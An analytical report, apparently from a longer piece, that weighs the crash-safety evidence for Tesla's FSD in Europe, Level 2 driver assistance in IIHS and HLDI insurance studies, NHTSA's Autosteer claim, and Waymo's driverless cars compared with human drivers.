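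The June figures come from Vasquez's *Tesla Published Its First European FSD Safety Report*, the July figures from Thai, and the August figures from Alvarez. The last two columns are calculated from the counts.

| Data through | FSD collisions on highways | FSD collisions on other roads | Tesla's multiple, all roads | Multiple off highways | Multiple with manual drivers' road mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
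| 5 June, Netherlands | 0 in 16.6 million km | 3 in 7.0 million km | 3.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 26 July, five countries | 0 in 41.9 million km | 6 in 23.8 million km | 5.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 24 August, five countries | 3 in 65.5 million km | 9 in 36.6 million km | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

Highway driving again inflates the headline multiples, since it made up 64% of FSD kilometers in the August data but only 45% of manual ones. Weighting FSD's collision rates by the manual drivers' mix of roads removes this effect. In August, FSD had 0.046 collisions per million km on highways and 0.246 on other roads, so its adjusted rate is 0.45 × 0.046 + 0.55 × 0.246 = 0.157. The manual rate was 0.484, which is 3.1 times as high, compared with 4.1 times before the adjustment.

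The FSD collision counts are also very small. In the July data, manually driven Teslas had 368 collisions in 514.5 million km off highways. At that rate, FSD would have had 17 collisions in its 23.8 million km, but it had six. Chance alone would produce six or fewer only about once in 500 times, so the difference is probably real, but its size is much less certain. The manual collision rate was 2.8 times FSD's, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 to nearly 8. Two more FSD collisions would have cut the multiple to 2.1, and two fewer would have raised it to 4.3.

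The Dutch figures in June were even weaker evidence. Cars using FSD had three collisions on non-highway roads, compared with the five expected at the manual-driving rate, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

Small numbers cause a different problem on highways. Tesla claimed a multiple of 8.5 for July, although there were no collisions and so no finite multiple could be calculated. At the manual rate, there would have been 8.6 collisions over that distance, so Tesla seems to have counted zero collisions as one. There were three collisions in the next 23.6 million km, and the highway multiple fell to 5.1, although nothing suggests that FSD got worse in August.

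The most striking result came from Belgium, where Matta's *150 vs. 1* reports one FSD collision in 9.5 million km off highways between mid-June and the end of August, compared with 150 in 146.9 million km of manual driving. The manual collision rate was nearly 10 times the FSD rate, but a second FSD collision would have halved that ratio. Subtracting Belgium from the August totals leaves a ratio of about 2 for the other four countries, though the dates don't match exactly. Citing Belgium alone would therefore exaggerate the difference across the five countries.

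Even with matched roads and more kilometers, the comparison would still be between different groups of drivers. *Tesla legt neue Sicherheitsdaten zu FSD in Europa vor* (Hesse, 2026) quotes Tesla's announcement that more than 70,000 people in the five countries were using FSD by September. The Dutch total for manual driving covered all Tesla drivers in the country. Vasquez notes that early adopters may be unusually attentive, but also that some deliberately take FSD through Amsterdam's canal streets to see whether it fails.

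Vasquez argues that Tesla's figures on driving behavior may be more informative than its collision counts, because they involve thousands of events. In the August data, automatic emergency braking was 13.8 times less frequent with FSD on. With counts that large, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but confounding still could. Heavy traffic causes both collisions and emergency braking, so if drivers avoid using FSD in heavy traffic, both would be less frequent with FSD on even if FSD were no safer.

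Tesla's figures on horn use illustrate the difficulty. FSD can't sound the horn, so every honk comes from the driver, yet drivers honked 68% to 87% less often with FSD on. The software may drive so calmly that people have less reason to honk. People may also switch it on in calmer traffic, or react less when they aren't driving. The data can't separate these explanations, and many of the other measures have the same problem.

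### Better comparisons

The easiest improvement would be to publish crash rates for narrower conditions, such as rainy evenings on urban roads. Tesla says it can't currently sort its whole fleet's driving this way, but a sample would be enough. Goodall suggests sampling short segments of trips. Tesla could draw, say, 10,000 random segments with FSD on and 10,000 with it off, and have people label the weather, light and traffic in each. It could then estimate how many miles each group drove in each condition, and labeling the crashes the same way would give a crash rate for each. Tesla already employs people to annotate video from its cars. According to Carrier Management, about 300 of them worked in its Utah office before the Austin launch.

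Comparing whole trips would account for crashes that happen after drivers take over. Suppose someone uses FSD for nine miles of a ten-mile commute, takes over at a busy junction, and crashes ten seconds later. Tesla would count nine crash-free miles for FSD and attribute the crash to manual driving. A trip-based comparison would count the whole commute as assisted, including the junction and the crash, and compare it with manual commutes between the same places at the same time of day.

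Comparing trips by the same driver on the same route, with and without FSD, would also remove differences between people. Many owners drive to work with FSD on some days and without it on others. But they choose which days to use it, and that could bias the comparison. A driver might leave FSD off in a storm, which would make it look safer than it is, or turn it on when tired, which would make it look less safe. Researchers would also need to pool a huge number of drivers, because at the manual rate of 0.45 major collisions per million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has one about every 185 years.

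Tesla applied part of this idea in fixed-route tests in six European cities. It ran more than 230,000 checks at particular roundabouts, traffic lights and crossings, in different weather and at different times of day. According to Alvarez, FSD passed 98.3% of them in clear weather and 98.9% in rain. The results make it less likely that rain alone is a serious weakness, but they don't show whether FSD is safer than a human driver, because that would require people to drive the same routes and be scored the same way.

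Random assignment is the best way to remove bias from drivers' choices, including bias from differences that nobody thought to measure. Tesla could hold a lottery among owners who want FSD but don't have it, and give half of them free access for a year. With enough people, the two groups would have similar cars, roads, ages and habits. Researchers would compare all major collisions in each group, whether or not FSD was on. If they counted only the miles with FSD on, the comparison would again be biased by drivers choosing to use it on easy miles.

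Such a trial would be large but feasible. Suppose people with access use FSD for half their miles and have 60% fewer major collisions on those miles, roughly the reduction in Tesla's figures. Their total number of major collisions would fall by 30%. A trial with about 27,000 drivers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction within a year. Tesla had 1.74 million paying FSD customers in 2026. Including minor collisions would reduce the number of drivers needed, but the trial would then measure a less important outcome.

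Tesla could also randomize without withholding the software for a year. It sends updates to cars over the internet, so it could choose at random which owners get access first and compare crashes until the rest get it. Either trial would measure only supervised driving, but comparing randomly assigned groups would be much simpler than arguing over who switched FSD on and where.

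## What independent studies find about driver assistance and crashes

Outside researchers can compare cars that have driver assistance with similar cars that don't, though they can't randomly assign Tesla's software to drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), have made such comparisons for several carmakers. Insurers fund both organizations, and HLDI receives claims data covering 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. The two organizations have so far found little evidence that Level 2 assistance prevents crashes, but most of the systems they studied were older and simpler than FSD (Supervised).

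### Having a system and using it

Tesla compares miles driven with the software on and off. IIHS and HLDI compare cars that have a system with cars that lack it, and count crashes whether or not the system was on. This avoids the bias that comes from drivers using the system mainly in easy conditions. But if owners rarely switch it on, a real benefit can be too small to detect in the average.

Many owners rarely use driver assistance, according to research reviewed in *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024). In a trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers had the system on for an average of 8% to 20% of their highway miles, depending on the version, and individual drivers ranged from 0.2% to 65%. In a study of GM vehicles with Super Cruise, 28% of the vehicles never used it. The rest used it for an average of 40% of their miles on roads where it worked, though nearly half of them used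 it for less than 10%.

If a system prevents 25% of highway crashes while it is on, and drivers use it for 40% of their highway miles, cars with the system will have about 10% fewer highway crashes. The effect on all crashes is smaller. In 2021, just 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstates, the crashes a highway system is most likely to prevent. A system that prevented all of these crashes while it was on, and was on half the time, would prevent about 3% of all crashes.

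### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has a much better record. It stays on and acts only when a crash is imminent, so it is active in nearly every car that has it. Tesla quotes a figure that AEB halves rear-end crashes, and two American studies that Cicchino cites, each covering several carmakers, support it. According to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), IIHS found in 2022 that AEB also reduces pedestrian crashes by 27%, although it works less well at night.

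Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) describes similar benefits in a study of Mazdas built between 2015 and 2023, which HLDI reported in March 2026. Cars with AEB had 13% fewer property damage claims, and cars with a larger bundle of features had up to 39% fewer. The bundle included adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and automatic braking in reverse. But Axios' list of the bundle's features doesn't include lane centering, the continuous steering that turns cruise control into Level 2 assistance. The 39% is therefore not evidence that Level 2 assistance prevents crashes.

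Cars with Level 2 driver assistance usually also have automatic emergency braking (AEB). If researchers compared them with cars that have neither, they would credit Level 2 assistance with preventing crashes that AEB prevented. A fair test compares cars that have both with cars that have only AEB.

### Claims for BMWs and Nissans

HLDI made this comparison for two carmakers in 2021. Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with AEB and collision warnings had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than those without. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, brought no further reduction.

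HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) covered 8 million insured vehicle-years (one vehicle-year is one car insured for one year). BMW gave HLDI the identification numbers of cars with each feature. HLDI adjusted for model year, location, and the driver's age, gender and marital status, among other things. The table compares cars with each package to cars that had none of these features.

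| BMW and Mini package | Fewer claims for damage to others' property | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AEB with collision and lane warnings | 13% | 10% to 16% |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | 25% | 13% to 35% |
| The same, plus lane centering and front cross-traffic alert | 25% | 21% to 29% |

Adaptive cruise control seems to help, but Cicchino found that BMWs with it also had better automatic emergency braking (AEB). On some models, AEB worked only up to 35 mph in cars without adaptive cruise control but at all speeds in cars with it. The better AEB could account for the whole difference between the first two rows.

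Lane centering, which completes the Level 2 system, seems to add no benefit. But the middle package accounted for less than 1% of the insured time, so HLDI couldn't measure its effect precisely. If the last two estimates are independent, the data are consistent with anything from lane centering cutting these claims by about 15% to raising them by about 16%.

### Looking only at highway crashes

Insurance claims include many parking-lot bumps that no highway system could prevent, and HLDI's data didn't show the type of road. Cicchino, a researcher at IIHS, therefore counted the crashes most likely to show a benefit, those in which the car ran into the back of another vehicle or drifted out of its lane on a highway. The study used police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 for the same BMW and Nissan models, and took mileage from odometer readings.

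The Nissan highway results appeared to favor driver assistance. Rogues with AEB had 49% fewer rear-end crashes on highways than Rogues without it, and those that also had ProPILOT had 62% fewer. Cicchino then repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use ProPILOT and its lane centering works only behind another vehicle. If ProPILOT were responsible, the benefit should have largely disappeared on these roads.

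The table shows that it didn't. Each figure compares cars that had the Level 2 system with cars that had only the corresponding crash-avoidance feature. The BMW figure for slow roads comes from *ADAS and Automated Driving* (Moore, 2025), a presentation by an HLDI executive to insurance regulators.

| Crashes | Fewer on highways (95% confidence interval) | Fewer on slow roads (95% confidence interval) |
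|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 26% (0% to 45%) | 43% (20% to 59%) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 25% (0% to 44%) | 31% (7% to 49%) |
| BMW, lane departure | 11% (32% fewer to 17% more) | 21% (not statistically significant) |

Something else about the Rogues or their drivers probably explains much of the difference. Better headlights may be part of it. IIHS (2024) found from Nissan's marketing materials that Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better of two headlight types. On highways, these cars had 43% fewer lane departures in the dark than cars with lane departure prevention alone, but only 13% fewer in daylight. Headlights can't be the whole explanation, because other IIHS research found that better ones prevent only about 15% of single-vehicle crashes at night. People who paid extra for ProPILOT may also have been more careful drivers.

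ProPILOT owners may have had fewer crashes on slow roads because they drove less on them. Cicchino knew each group's total mileage but not how much of it was on highways. If ProPILOT owners did more highway driving, the study would also underestimate the system's benefit on highways. But to explain the whole 43% difference in rear-end crashes, their share of miles on slow roads would have to be 43% smaller than that of other Rogue owners. A preference for highways is unlikely to produce a difference that large, though a smaller one could explain part of the result.

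IIHS president David Harkey concluded that partial automation, the institute's term for Level 2, is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". This is sensible advice for buyers, who shouldn't rely on a safety benefit that researchers have looked for and not found. But it overstates the evidence, because these studies could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

### The 40% drop after Autosteer

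The best-known official evidence in Tesla's favor came from NHTSA. In January 2017, the agency closed an investigation it had opened after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, and reported that Teslas' crash rate had fallen by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. Musk quoted the figure the same day, and Tesla repeatedly used it to defend itself after later fatal crashes, according to The Drive.

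The figure compared crash rates before and after Autosteer was installed. According to a footnote, the rates covered all miles driven in each period and were "not limited to actual Autopilot use". This is a legitimate comparison, similar to the ones IIHS and HLDI make, but it requires an accurate count of the miles driven before and after installation.

NHTSA did not publish the crash or mileage data behind its percentage. Quality Control Systems, a small data-analysis company in Maryland, requested the data in February 2017 and received it 641 days later, after suing the Department of Transportation. The company's *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) shows that much of the mileage data was missing.

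NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla instead supplied the last reading before installation and the first one after it, and for many cars one or both were blank. If a car's last reading before installation was 1,000 miles and its next was 9,000, NHTSA counted 1,000 miles before Autosteer and ignored the next 8,000, although the car had driven some of them without Autosteer. If the earlier reading was missing, NHTSA counted no miles before Autosteer but still counted any crashes in that period.

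| Mileage at installation | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles counted before | Airbag crashes after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Between two different readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| No reading before, one after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| No reading before or after | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
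| All cars, including a few others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

The bottom row shows 1.33 airbag crashes per million miles before Autosteer and 0.81 after, a drop of 39%. But 18 of the 86 crashes before Autosteer involved cars with no pre-Autosteer miles in the data. Without the two groups of cars missing those miles, the rates are 1.05 before and 0.94 after, a drop of 11%.

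Even the 11% is unreliable, because the cars with two different readings together drove about 59 million miles that NHTSA didn't count. If all those miles came before Autosteer was installed, that group's crash rate rose by about 60% after installation. If they all came afterward, it fell by 77%. The actual change is somewhere between those figures, but we can't tell where from the data.

Only the 5,714 cars in the first row have complete mileage. Their crash rate rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Quality Control Systems doesn't vouch for the data, so the increase is not good evidence that Autosteer made Teslas more dangerous. These cars are only 13% of the total. The data also leave out any car scrapped after a crash before it could receive Autosteer, which makes the earlier crash rate look too low. And in Quality Control Systems' statistical model, cars that drove farther were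 less likely to have an airbag crash, a strange result that suggests the data may still contain errors.

Even with complete mileage data, part of any improvement in the crash rate could have been due to automatic emergency braking and collision warnings rather than Autosteer. Tesla activated those features first, so some of the miles before Autosteer were driven without them. NHTSA could have checked this by looking at Teslas of the same age that never received Autopilot, but it asked only about cars that had it.

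By May 2018, NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory", according to Quality Control Systems. When the reanalysis appeared, the agency told Autocar it was reviewing the report. Neither the 40% decrease in crashes nor the 59% increase should count as evidence of Autosteer's effect.

### Other insurance evidence on Tesla and its rivals

HLDI's study of Tesla had more favorable results than its BMW and Nissan studies. CollisionWeek's *HLDI Reports Tesla Model S with Advanced Features Have Fewer Physical Damage* (2018) reported that, among Model S cars from 2014 to 2016, enabling Autopilot was associated with 13% fewer collision claims, which pay for damage to the insured driver's own car. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

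The study found no clear change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. If Autopilot had stopped many Teslas from running into other cars, those property claims should have fallen too. Autopilot may have prevented crashes that damaged only the Tesla, such as running off the road, or something else may have changed when owners received it. By March 2024, Harkey had told Reuters that insurance data showed "no reduction in claims" from the more advanced systems, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024).

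HLDI has also compared the 2019 Tesla Model 3 with other midsize luxury cars. Moore's presentation describes four comparison groups, narrowed in turn by price, whether AEB was standard, and whether steering assistance was available. This makes the cars more alike, but a Model 3 still differs from a gasoline sedan in many ways besides Autopilot. A lower claim rate would favor the Model 3 but wouldn't show which of its features was responsible.

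Cicchino cites a 2022 study that found no meaningful difference in highway rear-end or lane departure crashes between GM vehicles with Super Cruise and those without it. A later study of Cadillac drivers found less hard braking with Super Cruise on than during manual driving in similar conditions, which is encouraging but isn't a measurement of crashes.

Federal crash reports cover newer systems but don't give the total miles driven with them. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* sorts more than 2,500 of these reports, from 2021 to July 2024, by speed, lighting and location, but could not calculate a crash rate without mileage.

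In July 2026, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies said insurers still needed credible figures on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before they could price automated miles differently from human-driven ones (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

### What the studies could have missed

The Nissan study had only 69 highway lane-departure crashes by cars with ProPILOT and 204 by cars with lane departure prevention alone. With so few crashes, the study could reliably detect only a reduction of about a third or more. If owners used ProPILOT for 40% of their highway miles, it would have to prevent more than 80% of lane-departure crashes while it was on to produce a reduction that large. Detecting a 10% reduction would take at least 700 such crashes by cars with ProPILOT, even with an unlimited number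 of comparison cars.

The same weakness means the studies can't rule out harm. The BMW result is consistent with up to 17% more lane departures among cars with Level 2 assistance. If owners used it for 40% of their highway miles, a 17% increase overall would mean about 42% more lane departures while it was on. Such an increase is possible because drivers can be distracted while using the system, as the BlueCruise crashes showed, but nothing in the BMW or Nissan data indicates that it happened.

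The results are also weak evidence about FSD (Supervised) in 2026. The BMWs date from 2013 to 2017 and the Rogues from 2017 to 2019, and their systems mostly followed lanes and kept a distance from the car ahead. FSD also handles intersections and city streets, where far more crashes happen, so the 6% limit on what a highway system can prevent doesn't apply to it. FSD could therefore raise or lower the crash rate much more than ProPILOT.

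FSD would be easier to study than ProPILOT in one respect. Nissan sold ProPILOT with other equipment, but two Teslas of the same model and year can have identical headlights, brakes and sensors even if only one owner pays for FSD. If Tesla told HLDI which cars had FSD and when, as BMW did for its features, HLDI could compare their insurance claims. People who buy FSD may still differ from people who don't, but researchers could check for this by comparing the two groups' claims from before the buyers subscribed.

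## How driverless Waymo cars were compared with human drivers

No human supervises a driverless car, so its crash record is direct evidence of how it performs alone, and researchers don't have to estimate and subtract a supervisor's contribution. Waymo is the only company that routinely publishes its driverless mileage, which outside researchers need to turn crash counts into rates.

Waymo's safety data hub compares the company's driverless cars with human drivers in five metropolitan areas. The latest figures as of early December cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported them in September. The crash counts below were calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo gives.

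| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo starts with the crashes it must report to NHTSA under the Standing General Order. It leaves out those in which nothing touched its car and those in which its car was legally parked, because police databases don't count such vehicles either. It then sorts the rest by severity, because minor contacts would otherwise dominate the comparison. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reports, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

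The human benchmark comes from state records of police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo limits both to passenger vehicles on surface streets (all roads except freeways). Like Tesla, it counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes.

Waymo next adjusts for where in each county its cars drive, using a method that Chen and colleagues at the company published in 2024. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. The county average is 2.8. If they did 70% of their driving downtown, as a taxi fleet might, their average would be 4.8. Comparing that fleet with the county average would therefore make it look worse just because of where it drives. The adjustment weights the human crash rate in each small square of the map by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.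 Waymo publishes the data for each square, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

The last step corrects the human injury benchmark for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and correcting for this raises the benchmark by 47%. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The other two outcomes have no correction because no good estimate of underreporting exists for them, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it should.

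| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 77% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 84% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 77% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 90% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 92% |

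Human drivers' crash rates vary far more from city to city than Waymo's do. A single national benchmark would not have shown this, and Waymo advises against using one.

### How solid the results are

The serious-injury figure is the most quoted and the least precise, because it is based on only three crashes, against 58 expected. Waymo also states it as "20x fewer". A fourth crash would have lowered that multiple from about 19 to 14.5, but the percentage reduction only from 95% to 93%.

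Waymo also uses a stricter test to count its own serious crashes than to count human drivers'. It requests police reports only for crashes it reported to NHTSA as serious or fatal, and counts those in which the police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. If Waymo reported an injury as moderate and the police recorded it as incapacitating, the crash would count in the human benchmark but not in Waymo's total. The total also leaves out any crash for which Waymo couldn't get the police report in time. Five missed crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 86%.

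The airbag and injury results are based on many more crashes and also show which types of crashes account for the benefit. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 241 airbag crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 12. They had no single-vehicle airbag crashes, compared with 54 expected. The reduction in rear-end crashes was much smaller, with 34 compared with 57 expected, because a car can't do much to avoid being hit from behind at a red light.

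Robotaxis have fewer rear-end crashes than human drivers do. This suggests that the common complaint about them, that they brake unpredictably and cause other drivers to run into them, does not describe a large problem.

The reductions have lasted as the fleet has grown. Over 7.1 million miles through October 2023, Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark. Their next peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, and the reduction is still 96% at nearly five times that mileage.

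### The IIHS study

Waymo employees wrote those papers, so a study from the insurance industry is a valuable check. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS used the same federal crash reports and Waymo's mileage, but chose the crashes and the benchmark differently.

The comparison began with 1,692 federal records of Level 4 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were updates or duplicates, since Waymo and the contractor that employs its test drivers both had to report the same crash. Removing those left 977 incidents. Of these, 239 were excluded because they happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. Excluding two more that had no usable description left 736.

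For each incident, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They always counted an incident as reportable if an airbag fired, but usually not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They also ignored damage that was significant only because robotaxis carry expensive sensors in exposed places. They judged 80 incidents reportable and 79 "maybe", and counted both to be cautious. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

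The human benchmark covered about 900,000 driver involvements in police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. It included no correction for unreported crashes because the test of what a reasonable person would report already allows for them.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
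|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All | 64 | 50.0 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result shows very little because it rests on so few crashes. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over that distance, and Waymo had two. If Waymo had had one, its crash rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

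The total could also mislead because Waymo did more than half of its driving in Phoenix, while people did less than half of theirs there. Weighting the human crash rates by Waymo's mileage in each city removes this difference and gives 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer, nearly the same reduction as before.

A bigger worry is how IIHS decided which crashes to count. The sample contained 372 driverless Waymo incidents. Waymo's crash rate would have been 83% higher than the human rate if IIHS had counted them all, and 88% lower if it had counted only the clearly reportable ones. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 incidents they left out. That is hard to believe, because they deliberately counted doubtful cases.

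The IIHS researchers may have missed some crashes, though. The federal reports note police involvement in 68% of the crashes they classed as reportable, 42% of those they classed as possibly reportable and 16% of those they ruled out. These percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 the researchers counted, although they took the percentages to mean that police probably heard about even fewer than 159. If Waymo's driverless crashes followed the same pattern, about 83 of them involved the police, and the crash rate was 59% below the human rate. Police may also take more interest in a robotaxi with minor damage than in an ordinary car.

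### Two answers for San Francisco

IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was 35% lower than that of human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Part of the gap is due to severity, because Waymo's figure covers only crashes with injuries. In the IIHS sample, Waymo's injury crash rate in the city was 76% below the human rate, based on only five Waymo injury crashes.

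Most of the remaining difference is in the human benchmarks. IIHS used a rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, which covers the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and surrounding places. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, leaving a factor of 3.6. Waymo's cars mostly stayed in the city of San Francisco, which is denser than the region, and Waymo's benchmark gives the most weight to the parts of the city where they drove.

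Waymo's benchmark is the better match in principle, but its high value deserves some suspicion because it makes the reduction look larger. A stricter test compares Waymo's own rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which includes injuries that nobody would report to the police, with the IIHS benchmark of 1.27. Waymo's rate is still 47% lower. This isn't a proper estimate because the two figures cover different years, but the choice of benchmark is much more likely to change the size of Waymo's advantage than to eliminate it.

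### Insurance claims

The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims for Waymo's driverless cars and for human drivers. Other people make these claims when they hold a driver responsible for damage or injury. Over Waymo's first 3.8 million driverless miles, property-damage claims were 76% less frequent than for the human drivers, and there were no injury claims.

A second study covered 25.3 million miles, over which Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). Those totals are 88% and 92% lower than for human drivers, so human drivers would have had about 75 property-damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance.

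Swiss Re also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and the reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%. Having newer cars explains part of Tesla's advantage over the average American vehicle, but it explains little of Waymo's.

Claims are useful because insurers record them in much the same way for everyone. But the human benchmark depended on where car owners live, and people don't do all their driving near home. It also included freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than the streets where Waymo drove, so Waymo's true advantage may have been larger. Liability claims leave out most crashes that were someone else's fault, while the police data count crashes regardless of who caused them. The two sources give similar results.

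### Comparing crashes without mileage

A comparison of crash types can include companies that don't publish their mileage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort 828 Level 4 crashes from 2021 to 2024 into the categories of NHTSA's national crash sample, CRSS. The study then compared the mix of crashes for driverless cars with the mix for human drivers.

Under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried, two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. For crashes in which one car turned across another's path, the driverless share was 23% to 46% of the human share, depending on the definition. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 19% to 56%.

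The mix of crash types can't show who crashes less, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. But the mix is consistent with Waymo's crash rates, which fell most at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes.

Jang also found that in rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another car only about once for every eight times they were struck, whereas human-driven cars do both equally often. If driverless cars are hit more often because they brake abruptly, this ratio exaggerates how rarely they run into others. IIHS had found a similar pattern in two-vehicle collisions, in which Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice and were rear-ended 13 times. Both numbers were lower than the rates for human drivers would predict.

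Several quirks of the federal data could ruin a less careful comparison:

- Tow trucks are a poor sign of severity. In 791 crashes only the automated car left on a tow truck, and in only 159 did the other vehicle need one. Companies tow a robotaxi whenever it can't resume driving itself, even with trivial damage. Counting every tow made crashes while reversing look ten times as common as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no such crashes were left.
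- Companies describe driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "none" for the type of driver, while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, always entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects "none" gets Waymo's crashes and almost nobody else's.
- The companies write the descriptions. In 26 crashes the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car did the striking, but the language model, reading the description, agreed in only seven. Jang therefore relied on the contact points.

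The IIHS researchers used the same descriptions to judge fault, and considered Waymo's car the likely or possible main contributor in 10 of its 64 driverless crashes. That number could be too low if the descriptions biased their judgment as well, but this wouldn't affect the crash rate, which includes every crash regardless of fault.

### Empty cars

A robotaxi driving to pick up a passenger has nobody inside who could be injured, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger in the third quarter of 2026. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashed cars were empty. Of the crashes with an empty car, 81% only damaged property, compared with 55% of the crashes with passengers in the car.

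The objection is therefore correct about injury crashes. Jang estimated the effect of empty cars among more severe crashes. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human-driven cars' crashes and 28% of the driverless cars' crashes, but the driverless figure was 44% when the car had passengers. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the difference between 66% and 28%.

The 42% figure describes crashes that have already happened. Waymo also has fewer crashes, so its safety advantage doesn't shrink by 42%. If every Waymo crash had been as likely to injure someone as those with passengers aboard, Waymo's injury crashes would have risen from 183 to about 285, still 72% fewer than expected. This estimate is rough, because cars with passengers may drive different routes at different times.

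Airbag crashes fell by 82% as well. Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, so empty cars can't explain that result.

Miles driven without a passenger add traffic, which reduces the safety benefit of switching to a Waymo. Suppose someone switches from driving to riding in a Waymo, and the Waymo drives one empty mile for every mile with the passenger. Two Waymo miles then replace one human-driven mile. If Waymos have 18% of the human injury-crash rate per mile, the switch still cuts expected injury crashes by 64%. If half of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a train, four Waymo miles would replace each human-driven mile, and the reduction would shrink to 28%, ignoring any injuries on the walking and train trips.

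Crashes would increase if Waymo cars drove more than about 5.6 miles for each human mile they replaced. How much total traffic could grow before that happened depends on how much human driving robotaxis replaced. Traffic would have to grow by about 460% if they replaced all of it, while any growth would add crashes if they replaced none. Waymo's claim on its hub that traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased therefore doesn't follow from its own data.

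### Better drivers than average

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the area, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. That is the right benchmark for estimating how a city's crashes change when robotaxis replace typical driving, but a car could beat it and still drive less safely than a careful person.

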